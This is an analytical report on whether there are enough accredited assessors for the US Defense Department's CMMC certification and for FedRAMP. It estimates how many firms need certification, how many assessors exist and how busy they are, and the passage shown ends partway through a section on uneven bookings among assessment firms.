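# Assessor capacity under mandatory certification: CMMC, FedRAMP and frontier AI testing

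## What CMMC and FedRAMP require and who does the assessing

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's scheme for checking that its contractors protect sensitive government information. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives federal agencies evidence that the cloud services they want to keep their data on are secure. In both schemes, the government sets the requirements, and the company under review pays private organizations to do most of the checking.

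Setting a date for mandatory certification doesn't ensure that there will be enough qualified assessors. If there are too few, companies with sound security may lose business because no assessor is available. Proposals to require outside testing of the most capable AI models face the same problem, because few people can do the work.

### From self-reporting to outside checks

CMMC covers two kinds of information. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, defines federal contract information as material that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract, and that is not meant for public release. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires it to be protected. Engineering drawings for a military part are a typical example.

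Since 2017, contractors that handle CUI have had to follow SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For eight years the government largely relied on contractors' own word that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, traces CMMC to a 2019 finding by DoD's Inspector General that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. In 2022 the Inspector General looked at 10 research contractors and found all 10 in violation, as CSIS recounts. Ten firms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole industry, and a violation could mean one missing safeguard or dozens. But after about five years, the requirement alone had not made these firms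 comply.

A more recent case suggests what self-reporting can miss. In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies went for long periods without a system security plan, the basic document that describes a firm's systems and how it protects them, and failed to submit accurate assessments of their own security. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but an outside assessor would notice a missing security plan almost at once.

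The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required DoD to build a framework for contractor cybersecurity. DoD's first version drew complaints about cost and complexity, especially from small businesses, and the department finalized a simpler one in October 2024. For firms with CUI, the simpler version mostly adds verification of security requirements they already had to meet.

### The three levels

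The DoD office that needs the work decides which CMMC level a contract requires, based mainly on how sensitive the information is. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) describes an acquisition rule under which contracting officers will not award a contract, exercise an option or extend a contract's term unless the firm has a current passing result at the required level.

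| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor itself | Every year |
| 2 (self-assessment) | CUI | 110 | The contractor itself | Every 3 years |
| 2 (certification) | CUI, usually defense-related | 110 | A private assessment organization (C3PAO) | Every 3 years |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 more | A DoD assessment center (DIBCAC) | Every 3 years |

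At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A firm must hold a full Level 2 certification before the government team will start a Level 3 assessment, so every Level 3 contractor also takes up the time of private assessors (C3PAOs).

DoD suspended CMMC's third-party assessment phase on July 13, 2026, and the pause was still in place when Congress held a hearing that November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

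### A Level 2 certification assessment, step by step

A machine shop that makes aircraft parts from drawings that count as CUI, for example, begins by hiring a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO). C3PAOs must follow a procedural guide published by the Cyber AB, the nonprofit that oversees them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025), the preliminary steps are to confirm which entity is under assessment, frame the assessment, deal with conflicts of interest and sign a contract. Conflicts of interest limit who can assess a firm, because many people with CMMC credentials also work as consultants, and nobody may help assess a firm that they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment within the previous three years.

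The scope of an assessment is the set of equipment, software, people and facilities that the assessors will check. The governing regulation, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), includes anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI, along with the tools that protect those systems. For the machine shop, that would include the computers that hold the drawings and the firewall in front of them, but not a payroll system on a properly separated network. A firm that confines its CUI to one small network gives the assessors much less to examine.

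The assessors then work through the 110 requirements, which NIST's assessment guide breaks down into 320 objectives. A firm that fails one objective fails the whole requirement. The first requirement, for example, is to limit system access to authorized users, devices and automated processes. It has six objectives, because the firm must identify each of these three groups and also limit access to each.

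Assessors gather evidence in three ways. They read documents such as policies, configuration records and the system security plan. They interview staff to find out whether the people who run the systems follow the policies. They also test selected safeguards, for instance by watching someone try to log in without a second authentication factor. A self-reported score is less likely to be based on tests than on documents or interviews.

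If an assessor finds that a requirement is not met, the firm may be able to produce more evidence during the assessment or in the 10 business days after it. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the regulation allows some gaps to go into a plan of action, and the firm receives a conditional status. The status expires unless the firm fixes the gaps and has a C3PAO confirm the fixes within 180 days. A conditional pass therefore creates a second, smaller job for the same pool of assessors.

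A CMMC assessment team needs at least two people, a lead assessor and one other certified assessor. eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires a certified assessor who did not serve on the team to review the results for accuracy and completeness. The C3PAO then uploads the results to a DoD database and issues the certificate. Each assessment therefore takes some of the time of at least three certified people, although one reviewer can serve several teams.

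The certificate is valid for three years. If a firm first received a conditional status, the three years start on the date of that status, so they include the time the firm spent closing gaps. A firm that disagrees with its result can appeal to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final.

### Who authorizes the assessors

A program office under DoD's chief information officer sets the requirements for assessment, accreditation and training, and monitors The Cyber AB, the body that applies them. The Cyber AB (2024) describes itself as the sole authorized accreditation body for CMMC. According to GAO, it works for DoD under a contract that involves no payment from the department.

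The Cyber AB authorizes C3PAOs. An applicant must first go through a government review of foreign ownership and influence, then pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems, since it will handle sensitive evidence about other firms. The DoD center that carries out Level 3 assessments also assesses these applicants, so growth in the private market depends partly on a government office. Authorization is interim, and a C3PAO has 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies.

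A separate organization trains, tests and certifies the individuals. This was a subsidiary of the Cyber AB until December 2025, when the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional association, would take over the role. There are three grades of credential:

- A certified professional (CCP) can support an assessment team but cannot make its final determinations.
- A certified assessor (CCA) can make them. Candidates must already be certified professionals, with at least three years of cybersecurity experience and one year of assessment or audit work.
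- A lead assessor heads the team, and needs at least five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

All of them must also pass a government background investigation or its equivalent. At the end of 2025, there were 92 C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, including lead assessors.

The C3PAO decides whether to certify a firm and issues the certificate itself, without DoD approval. DoD can investigate afterwards, and if its own assessors find that the firm falls short, their result overrides the certificate.

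### The FedRAMP chain

FedRAMP starts much the same way. A cloud provider documents how its service meets a set of federal security controls, then hires a third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO. The 3PAO has its own accreditation, again based on ISO/IEC 17020. It tests the service and reports its findings, including the weaknesses that remain.

The 3PAO's report does not itself authorize the service. On the traditional route, the provider needs sponsorship from a federal agency that wants to use the service. An official at that agency reads the report and grants an authorization if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. FedRAMP's program office then reviews the package and lists the service publicly so that other agencies can reuse the work. Under a recent reform called 20x, a provider can go to the program office without an agency sponsor.

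This difference matters when estimating capacity. In CMMC, the private assessor's decision is the last step before a certificate, so a shortage of assessors directly causes a shortage of certificates. In FedRAMP, the government still has work to do after the private assessor finishes, so a provider with a complete report may still have to wait.

The two schemes also overlap, because a defense contractor may keep CUI in a commercial cloud only if the service has FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate baseline or higher, or meets equivalent requirements. The contractor's CMMC assessment still covers its own equipment that connects to the cloud.

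### Capacity, utilization and backlog

People who argue about whether a scheme has enough assessors often confuse three quantities. Capacity is the number of assessments the existing assessors could complete in a given period. Utilization is the number they actually complete, divided by capacity. Backlog is the number of firms that are ready and have asked for an assessment but have not had one.

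Suppose a scheme has 10 assessment teams, each able to complete 2 assessments a month, and 30 firms request an assessment every month. At 100 percent utilization, the teams complete 20 assessments a month, so the backlog grows by 10 firms a month and reaches 120 after a year. A firm that joins the queue then will wait about six months while the teams work through the 120 ahead of it. Five more teams would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it.

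Now suppose that only 12 firms a month request an assessment. Utilization falls to 60 percent and there is no backlog. This could happen even if thousands of firms had no certificate.

An uncertified firm might not be in the queue for many reasons. It may need only a self-assessment, or its current contracts may not require certification yet. It may still be fixing its systems and not be ready for an assessor. It may also leave defense work altogether, which GAO says small businesses might do because of the cost. Some firms are waiting to see what the government does. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 21.9 percent of respondents to a summer 2026 survey by the cybersecurity company Redspin had delayed certification or significantly slowed their efforts. Redspin's vice president is a lead CMMC assessor, so the company is not a neutral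 observer of demand, and the figure covers only those who answered. Still, the survey shows that firms can drop out of the queue, or put off joining it, without becoming certified.

The queue can also include firms that are already certified. Certification lapses after three years, so a firm that wants to keep its status has to be assessed again, by the same assessors that first-time applicants need.

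## Counting the firms to be assessed and the people who may assess them

Sizing a certification scheme requires counting the firms that will need a certificate and the people who can assess them. For CMMC, the count of assessors is fairly reliable because the bodies that certify assessors keep records. The count of firms is much less reliable. DoD knows which companies it pays directly, but it has no contracts with the subcontractors below them and doesn't track who they are.

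### How many firms need Level 2 certification

Three totals circulate: 76,598, about 80,000 and about 118,000.

The lowest estimate accompanied DoD's 2024 program rule (32 CFR part 170), which set up CMMC in its current form. Vendors often repeat the figure, as in Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026). According to the Federal Register, DoD estimated how many firms would fall under each level by combining data from the first version of CMMC with the judgment of its pricing office and its assessment center, DIBCAC.

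The figure of about 80,000 appears to come from a DoD town hall on the redesigned program. In MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments*, DoD official David McKeown explains that the department had hoped to separate firms with really important CUI from those with less important CUI. Its analysis found about 80,000 companies with CUI, and McKeown thought that probably all of them would need a Level 2 assessment. The difference between this figure and 76,598 is too small to matter for planning.

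The highest total, 118,289, comes from the 2025 contract rule (48 CFR), which allows contracting officers to write CMMC requirements into contracts. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, an average of 32,756 firms a year won DoD awards above the micro-purchase threshold, the limit for very small purchases.
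2. DoD assumed that 4,592 of them sold only off-the-shelf commercial products, which are exempt from CMMC. That left 28,164.
3. It assumed two bidders for every solicitation, which doubled the number to 56,328.
4. It assumed that each bidder brought five subcontractors, which multiplied the number by six, to 337,968.
5. It assigned 35 percent of these firms to Level 2 certification, or 118,289.

Only the first of these numbers is a count. The multiplication by six affects the total most, and DoD based it on expert judgment because it had no data on subcontractors. If each bidder had three subcontractors instead of five, the same method would give about 79,000 firms, which would close almost the whole gap between the two rules.

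The method also probably counts some firms more than once. A firm that loses one contract may win another, and one machine shop may supply several large contractors. DoD acknowledged in the 2024 rule that a company can be a prime contractor on one project and a subcontractor on others, but the 2025 calculation doesn't correct for this.

If 76,598 firms are 35 percent of all firms that do defense work, the total is about 219,000. GAO puts the number of companies that DoD relies on at approximately 200,000, much closer to 219,000 than to 337,968. GAO's figure may rest on DoD estimates, so it is only weak support for the lower total. Still, the two rules seem to differ in how many firms they count as working on defense contracts, rather than in the share of those firms that needs a certificate.

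The two estimates also had different uses. DoD made the 2025 estimate mainly to calculate the cost of short clerical tasks, such as the five minutes it takes to post a score in a database. Overcounting firms does little harm in that calculation, but it would lead someone planning assessor training to train too many people. About 77,000 firms is the better starting point for planning training, with 118,000 as a high case.

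These figures also cover different groups of firms. The 2025 rule's total of 118,289 includes 80,436 small firms, and the latter number is easily mistaken for the older estimate of about 80,000 firms of all sizes. Estimates for larger firms vary even more. In the 2024 rule, DoD expected 8,350 medium and large firms to need certification by a C3PAO, while the 2025 rule includes 37,853 large firms.

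### DoD's forecast, year by year

In the 2024 rule, DoD planned to phase in these firms over seven years, with the number of new firms peaking in year 4. It chose year 4 because it expected the assessment industry to have grown enough by then.

| Year | Medium and large firms | Small firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 382 | 517 |
| 2 | 673 | 1,926 | 2,599 |
| 3 | 2,252 | about 6,400 | about 8,700 |
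| 4 | 4,452 | about 12,700 | about 17,200 |

The small-firm figures for years 3 and 4 are extrapolated on the assumption that small firms outnumber larger ones by the same ratio as in year 2. This assumption fits DoD's statement that it modeled a similar rollout for every size of firm.

The opening pages of the 2024 rule give 135 as the number of C3PAO assessments that DoD expects in the first year. That figure covers only medium and large firms and is about a quarter of the full forecast for that year.

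Early demand was much higher than either number. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026), a podcast episode from a company that sells CMMC services, uses the Cyber AB's monthly data to report that 1,717 firms had Level 2 certification by the end of June 2026. About 450 of them were certified before the rollout began in November 2025. That leaves 1,265 new certificates in eight months, more than double the 517 that DoD forecast for the full first year. The hosts put the excess at about 1,200 because they include the earlier certificates.

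DoD had cautioned that actual numbers could differ significantly from its forecast. Firms may seek certification whenever they like, for instance to look more competitive to customers. By mid-August 2026 about 2,000 contractors had certificates, according to The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a response to a DoD request for comments. That is less than 3 percent of the 76,598 firms, though many of the rest are not waiting for an assessment.

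### Demand once the scheme is fully running

Because a Level 2 certificate lasts three years, steady demand is the number of firms divided by three:

- With 76,598 firms, it is about 25,500 assessments a year.
- With 118,289 firms, it is about 39,400 a year.

DoD assumes that after year 7 the number of firms entering the scheme will roughly equal the number leaving, so neither figure includes growth.

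Demand could exceed these figures for several reasons. The 118,289 firms in the 2025 rule exclude another 3,380 that need Level 3, which must get a Level 2 certificate first. Adding them brings the high case to about 40,600 assessments a year. A firm may also need more than one assessment, because CMMC applies to each information system that handles CUI, and a large company may have several. DoD's cost estimates for small firms assume one system each. They also assume that every firm passes on its first attempt, at least conditionally. Repeat assessments for firms that fail would add to the total, as would follow-up checks for firms with a conditional status.

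The number of assessments could also vary widely around the average of 25,500 a year. Suppose that about 17,200 new firms arrive in each of years 4, 5 and 6, that the remaining 13,200 arrive in year 7, and that every firm passes and renews exactly three years later. Assessors would then face about 30,900 assessments in year 7, 19,800 in year 8 and 25,900 in year 9, and the same pattern would repeat every three years. A workforce sized for the average would fall short by more than 5,000 assessments in the busiest year and have spare capacity in the quietest.

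The real pattern would be less regular, because some firms would renew early and others would leave. But when a phase-in brings many firms into a scheme at once, their renewals also tend to fall due together. A regulator could spread out these renewals by giving some firms a shorter or longer first certificate.

### Why firms without CUI may join the queue

All of these estimates depend on who needs a certificate. DoD does not require an assessment for a subcontractor that never handles protected information on its own systems. A supplier that works only on its customer's network, for example, would not need one.

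DoD sets the level only for the prime contractor, the company it contracts with directly. The prime contractor sets the level for its suppliers, and those suppliers do the same for theirs, so most suppliers get their level from another company. CSIS reports that prime contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose current work involves no CUI. The prime contractors aren't sure whether they will need to share CUI with these suppliers later, so they ask for the certificate in advance.

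This caution makes sense for the prime contractor, because the supplier has to arrange and pay for the assessment. DoD also gives prime contractors little help in being more selective. It said in the 2025 rule that it has no automated tool for them to look up a supplier's certification status, though suppliers may share it. It also declined to rule out that a prime contractor could lose an award because of a supplier's failings.

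CSIS points out that marking too many documents as CUI can bring unnecessary systems and employees into the scope of an assessment, which makes it take longer. Excessive marking can also add firms to the queue. If an engineer marks an ordinary bracket drawing as CUI, every shop that receives the drawing must protect it, and may need a certificate to keep working on the part. DoD's general policy is that CUI in its defense categories calls for an assessment by a C3PAO, so a wrong marking can be expensive for a small supplier.

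CSIS doesn't estimate how many firms these practices affect. If they added 10 percent to the 76,598 firms, assessors would have about 2,550 more assessments to do each year, whether or not the added firms had any CUI to protect. Workforce planners should therefore count the firms whose customers will demand a certificate, which may outnumber the firms that DoD's rules cover. Reformers could consider narrower CUI marking to reduce demand.

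### How many people can do the assessments

Most of the supply figures come originally from the Cyber AB or DoD. Two vendor compilations, ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) and Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem*, take the earlier numbers from the Cyber AB's monthly updates. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* (2026) adds a count of C3PAOs for March 2026.

| Date | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Of whom lead assessors | Certified professionals | Source |
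|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 314 | – | – | ISI |
| July 2025 | – | 455 | – | – | ISI |
| October 2025 | 83 | 567 | – | – | Secureframe |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | 290 | 1,339 | GAO |
| March 2026 | 103 | – | – | – | Secureframe |
| June 2026 | – | 1,013 | 596 | – | Summit 7 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | – | Over 2,000 | The Cyber AB |

Summit 7's total of 1,013 assessors appears to include the 596 lead assessors it lists separately. GAO counts lead assessors as part of the total, and the Cyber AB's figure of just over 1,100 two months later would not make sense if Summit 7's two figures added up to 1,609.

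The number of assessors more than tripled in 18 months, and growth rose from about 28 assessors a month between February and July 2025 to about 63 a month between December 2025 and June 2026. The number of lead assessors more than doubled in those last six months. Every team needs a lead assessor, so in December, when they were a minority, they could have run out while other assessors were still free. By June they were a majority, and a lead assessor can also fill the second place on a team.

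The number of C3PAOs grew much more slowly than the number of certified assessors, by about a third between October 2025 and August 2026. Secureframe considers the 103 C3PAOs of March 2026 few for the 80,000 firms it expects to need certification. But a C3PAO may have two assessors or dozens, so the number of C3PAOs is a poor measure of how many assessments they can do. The average C3PAO had about seven certified assessors in October 2025 and about ten in August 2026, so most of the growth in assessors came from C3PAOs adding people rather than from new C3PAOs.

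The number of credentialed assessors is only an upper limit on the workforce, since some of them don't do assessments or do them only part-time. The Cyber AB says the program was on course to have enough C3PAOs and assessors by the end of 2028, when DoD's original phase-in was due to finish. The Cyber AB has an interest in the program's survival, and its statement doesn't include a calculation.

### How a person becomes an assessor

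The first step is to become a certified professional (CCP). A candidate must take a course from an approved training provider, taught with approved materials, and then pass an exam. There were 46 approved providers in December 2025 and more than 50 by August 2026. Money can speed up this step, since employers can pay the fees and give staff time to study, and providers can run more classes if they can find instructors. According to GAO, there were 80 provisional instructors as of August 2025.

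New assessors come from the pool of certified professionals, which numbered 1,339 in December 2025. That count may include most or all of the 633 assessors, who had to earn the lower professional credential first. If so, only about 700 people were available to move up. Some of them may not want to, because the professional credential is also useful to consultants who help firms prepare for assessment.

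Candidates must then build up the required experience, which for a lead assessor includes five years in cybersecurity. A lead assessor also needs a further qualification at the level DoD calls advanced. Training money can't replace the years of experience. DoD planned to phase in CMMC over three years, so someone who started a cybersecurity career when the phase-in began could not have become a lead assessor before it ended.

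Higher pay can still increase the supply of assessors by attracting people who already have the experience. An auditor who has spent ten years checking companies against other security standards could qualify fairly quickly. But that auditor would have to give up some or all of their other work, which may include work for FedRAMP or another government scheme. A country that introduces several certification mandates at once can't count the same experienced people toward each.

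Candidates must also pass a Tier 3 background investigation, or an equivalent check if they are not eligible for one. The federal government uses Tier 3 investigations for Secret clearances, although passing one does not give a CMMC assessor a clearance. The investigation takes months, and neither the candidate nor the C3PAO can pay to speed it up. The government could shorten the wait by hiring more investigators or giving CMMC candidates priority, and some people have proposed dropping the requirement.

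ISI's figures suggest that the wait from application to approval was no more than about 10 or 11 months, if the scheme handled applications in order. By February 2025, 687 people had applied to become certified assessors and 314 had been approved. By July, applications had reached 939 and approvals 455, so applications were growing faster than approvals. Approvals passed 687 around January 2026 and 939 around May. Some applicants must have failed or withdrawn, so the typical successful applicant probably waited less. The figures don't separate time spent on the background investigation from time spent on exams and paperwork.

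A change in the security standard could cause further delays. CMMC still uses the second revision of NIST's standard, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Officials at the Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that, once DoD settled new rules, they might need up to a year to update courses and exams.

### How an organization becomes a C3PAO

The Cyber AB had to meet the Level 2 requirements, as do the C3PAOs it authorizes. It reports hiring an outside company to run its IT and security, buying a separate cloud environment for CUI, writing a large set of policies and records, and paying for a practice assessment. It found the practice assessment extremely helpful because its self-assessments had not been rigorous enough.

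A candidate with more money can finish most of this preparation sooner, but many don't have much to spend, since about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses. The Cyber AB points out that, unlike some defense contractors, they also can't charge these costs to the government, because they don't hold DoD contracts. They have to invest before they earn anything from assessments, and the return depends on DoD keeping the mandate in place.

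Money helps much less with the next step, DIBCAC's assessment of the candidate. DIBCAC typically schedules its assessments three to six months ahead, requests from other parts of DoD take priority, and not every candidate passes. In December 2025, 14 organizations were waiting for this assessment, and another 14 had passed it but did not yet have authorization from the Cyber AB.

The queue seems to have moved. Between December 2025 and August 2026 the number of C3PAOs rose by about 20, equivalent to most of the 28 organizations in the pipeline at the start. Existing C3PAOs can also take on more assessors without going through DIBCAC again, so the delay matters less. An experienced assessor who can't wait for a new company's authorization can work for an established one.

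DIBCAC could become a bigger constraint if DoD goes ahead with Level 3. DoD's 2025 estimate of 3,380 Level 3 firms would mean more than 1,100 assessments a year for DIBCAC, which had assessed 357 organizations in total by October 2024.

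## Converting assessor numbers into assessments a year

In June 2026, the month before DoD suspended the third-party phase, CMMC had 1,013 certified assessors. A short formula turns that headcount into a number of assessments:

annual capacity = (assessors × share active ÷ assessors per team) × assessments per team per month × 12

The part in parentheses is the number of working teams, and the rest is the number of assessments each team completes in a year. Only the number of assessors comes from official records. The other three terms are guesses of varying quality, and most of the disagreement over whether CMMC has enough assessors is about them.

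### Estimating each term

The share active, the fraction of certified assessors who are available for certification assessments, is the hardest term to estimate. Summit 7 assumes half of assessors are active. Secureframe assumes 40 percent, because many assessors mainly advise firms or run practice assessments.

Each team legally needs at least two assessors, plus part of the time of a separate reviewer. The regulation in eCFR requires the reviewer to also observe how the team works. After talking to several C3PAOs, Summit 7 assumes that one reviewer can cover four assessments a month. A team that completes two a month therefore uses half of a reviewer's time, for a total of 2.5 assessors per team. The true average is probably higher, since C3PAOs can add people to a team and may need to for large contractors.

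The last term is the number of assessments each team completes in a month. Secureframe says an assessment typically takes two to six weeks of active work. A team that handles one at a time could finish about two a month if each takes two weeks, and fewer than one if each takes six.

Official counts allow a rough check of Summit 7's assumption that a team completes two assessments a month. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck, Timing the CMMC Assessment Market* (2026) includes a transcript of the Cyber AB's March 2026 town hall, where a speaker reported 116 assessments in progress. C3PAOs issued about 178 certificates that month. If assessments were starting and finishing at the same steady rate, the average one took 116/178 of a month, or about three weeks. A team working on one assessment at a time would then complete about 1.5 a month, so completing two would require some overlap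 between jobs.

At 2.5 assessors each, 116 assessments would occupy 290 people, or 38 percent of the 759 assessors certified at the time. That share would be lower if some people worked on two assessments at once, and we can't tell from it how many of the other assessors were free to take work.

### A worked example for June 2026

With Summit 7's assumptions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Half of 1,013 assessors is about 506 active assessors.
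2. At 2.5 per team, they form about 202 teams.
3. At two assessments a month each, the teams can complete about 405 assessments a month.
4. Over 12 months, that is about 4,850 assessments.

If every assessor were active, capacity would be about 9,700 a year.

Once the scheme is fully running, steady demand is about 25,500 assessments a year. The June workforce could complete about 4,850 a year, or 19 percent of that demand, with half its members active, and 38 percent with all of them active. Because certificates last three years, 4,850 assessments a year can keep at most about 14,600 firms certified at once, while DoD expects 76,598 to need certificates.

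Under these assumptions, each certified assessor accounts for 4.8 assessments a year, or 9.6 if everyone is active. Meeting steady demand would take about 5,300 assessors, or about 2,700 if everyone is active. With DoD's higher count of 118,289 firms, it would take about 8,200 assessors, or about 4,100 if everyone is active.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay as Summit 7 set them in June.

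| Assumption | Annual capacity of 1,013 assessors | Assessors needed for 25,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Summit 7's June values | 4,850 | 5,300 |
| All assessors active | 9,700 | 2,700 |
| 40 percent active | 3,900 | 6,600 |
| One more assessor on each team | 3,500 | 7,400 |
| One assessment a month per team | 2,400 | 10,600 |
| One assessment a week per team* | 8,100 | 3,200 |

*At this speed each team needs a full-time reviewer, so the row uses three assessors per team.

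The weekly pace comes from Summit 7's *The Numbers Behind CMMC Assessment Capacity* (2026), an earlier episode of the same podcast. In May, the hosts calculated that 766 assessors could complete 12,240 assessments a year, or 6,144 with half of them active. By the next count, the number of assessors had grown by about 250, or 32 percent, but the hosts' estimate with half of them active had fallen to about 4,850 because they now used a more cautious assumption of two assessments a month instead of four.

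The scheme produced 279 certifications in June, so its capacity was at least that many a month, or about 3,350 a year. This rules out some of the more pessimistic combinations of assumptions. For example, if half of assessors were active and each team finished only one assessment a month, the scheme could not have produced more than about 200 certifications in June. If assessors never became more productive than they were that month, meeting steady demand would take about 7,700 of them.

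### How busy the assessors have been

Summit 7 estimates that assessors had capacity for 405 assessments in June, and they added 279 certifications, or 69 percent of that. From November 2025 to June 2026, it estimates that they could have completed 2,487 assessments, and they added 1,265 certifications, or 51 percent. The hosts conclude that there is no shortage of assessors and that contractors aren't ready.

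ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck coming* (2026) gives a much lower utilization of 8 percent for February 2026, when C3PAOs completed 125 certifications against a capacity of 1,496. That capacity is exactly twice 748, the number of assessors that Secureframe reports for the month. ISI Defense seems to assume that every assessor, working alone, completes two assessments a month, but the regulation doesn't allow assessors to work alone. Putting the same people into teams of 2.5 cuts capacity to about 600 and raises utilization to 21 percent. If only half of them were active, utilization was 42 percent.

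Secureframe offers three models of assessor utilization for March 2026. Utilization is 12 percent if, again, every assessor works alone, and 59 percent if all 759 assessors work in teams and each team does one assessment a month. Secureframe considers the third model, at 39 percent, the most realistic. It assumes that 40 percent of assessors are active and that each averages 1.5 assessments a month, for a total of 455 assessments a month.

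But the 39 percent model doesn't account for assessors working in teams. If each active assessor works on 1.5 assessments a month, and each assessment needs 2.5 assessors, the total is 182 assessments, not 455. C3PAOs issued 178 certificates that month, so with this correction, Secureframe's preferred assumptions would put utilization at 98 percent. I wouldn't put much weight on 98 percent either, since Secureframe's 40 percent is a guess, but it shows how little support there is for the claim that most assessors are idle.

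A comparison over time is fairer if the assumptions stay fixed, so the next table applies Summit 7's June assumptions to each monthly count. The June count is from Summit 7 and the others are from Secureframe.

| Month | Certified assessors | Estimated monthly capacity | New certifications | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 567 | 227 | 65 | 29% |
| November 2025 | 623 | 249 | 28 | 11% |
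| December 2025 | 635 | 254 | 100 | 39% |
| January 2026 | 688 | 275 | 214 | 78% |
| February 2026 | 748 | 299 | 123 | 41% |
| March 2026 | 759 | 304 | 178 | 59% |
| June 2026 | 1,013 | 405 | 279 | 69% |

The monthly counts are noisy, partly because they come from town halls that don't fall exactly at month's end. Certifications also understate the work done, because assessors spend time on firms that fail. Still, utilization has risen since the autumn. Between March and June, the workforce grew by 33 percent and monthly certifications by 57 percent, although Summit 7 says the number of assessors is growing faster than the number of firms ready to use them.

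Another Secureframe argument for spare capacity is that certifications should rise with the number of assessors if assessors are the constraint. In November, certifications fell by 57 percent while the number of assessors grew by 10 percent, and something similar happened in February. This is reasonable evidence that assessors weren't the limit in those months. It is weaker evidence about later months, because a new assessor may not finish a first assessment until well after being certified.

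### The case for a shortage

GAO provides the most independent evidence on this side, although it reviewed DoD's planning and did not estimate capacity. It found that DoD's plans for CMMC fully covered six of seven elements of a comprehensive strategy. The exception was planning for outside factors. DoD had not assessed or documented what it would do if private assessors couldn't carry out enough assessments.

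Officials told GAO that they hadn't done this because such factors were outside the department's control, and that they weren't aware they needed to. They expected to manage the risk by waiving assessment requirements. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendation to document these factors and develop ways to address them. It had already given the problem some thought. It wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the phase-in was partly meant to allow time to train enough assessors, but this doesn't address what the department would do if the industry fell behind.

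Companies that carry out assessments make stronger claims. Coalfire Federal's *The CMMC Capacity Crunch Has Quietly Started. Are You Ready?* (2026) said in January that there were under 600 certified assessors, that future demand would require 2,000 to 3,000, and that many C3PAOs already had full schedules for 2026. The assessor count was slightly out of date, as GAO's December figure was 633. The 2,000 to 3,000 estimate fits the formula only if nearly all assessors are active. If half were active, 3,000 assessors could complete about 14,400 assessments a year, well short of steady demand.

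KLC Consulting, another C3PAO, reported in spring 2026 that it was taking bookings well into 2027. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), an article on the trade site ExecutiveGov, quotes two outside experts who think CMMC needs thousands of C3PAOs. That seems too many, since at the current average of about ten assessors each, about 530 C3PAOs would employ 5,300 assessors. But the experts wanted more competition to lower fees as well as shorten waits, which could justify more firms. One of them, Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, criticizes CMMC and told Host that long waits might help persuade DoD or Congress to change or scrap it.

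Most of the other participants have something to sell. Summit 7 sells CMMC services, ISI Defense sells compliance advice and Secureframe sells compliance software, so all three benefit if contractors believe that their main problem is preparation. Coalfire Federal and KLC Consulting sell assessments, and benefit if contractors hurry to book one. The Cyber AB is a nonprofit, but it charges a C3PAO $6,000 to apply and $15,000 for authorization. Each of them therefore has a reason to choose convenient values for the terms that nobody has measured. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, and most of the underlying counts come from the same town halls.

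The two positions also concern different periods. Summit 7's evidence covers the first eight months of the rollout, when few contracts required a certificate from a C3PAO. The fear of a shortage is mostly about later years, when tens of thousands of firms will need one. Assessors can be underused in 2026 and still number less than a fifth of what the full scheme requires.

### Why C3PAOs can be booked up while others have openings

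The reports of long bookings are harder to reconcile with the reports of idle assessors, since both describe the same months. Both could be true in at least three ways.

Demand may be concentrated on a few well-known firms. Suppose that 100 C3PAOs can each complete four assessments a month, and 280 new contractors request one each month. If 100 of those contractors insist on the ten best-known C3PAOs, which can complete only 40 assessments a month, the queue at those ten grows by 60 a month. After four months, they have six months of work waiting. The other 90 C3PAOs receive 180 requests a month, half of what they could handle. A contractor who calls one of the ten best-known firms will conclude that there is a severe shortage, although the industry as a whole is running at 55 percent of capacity.

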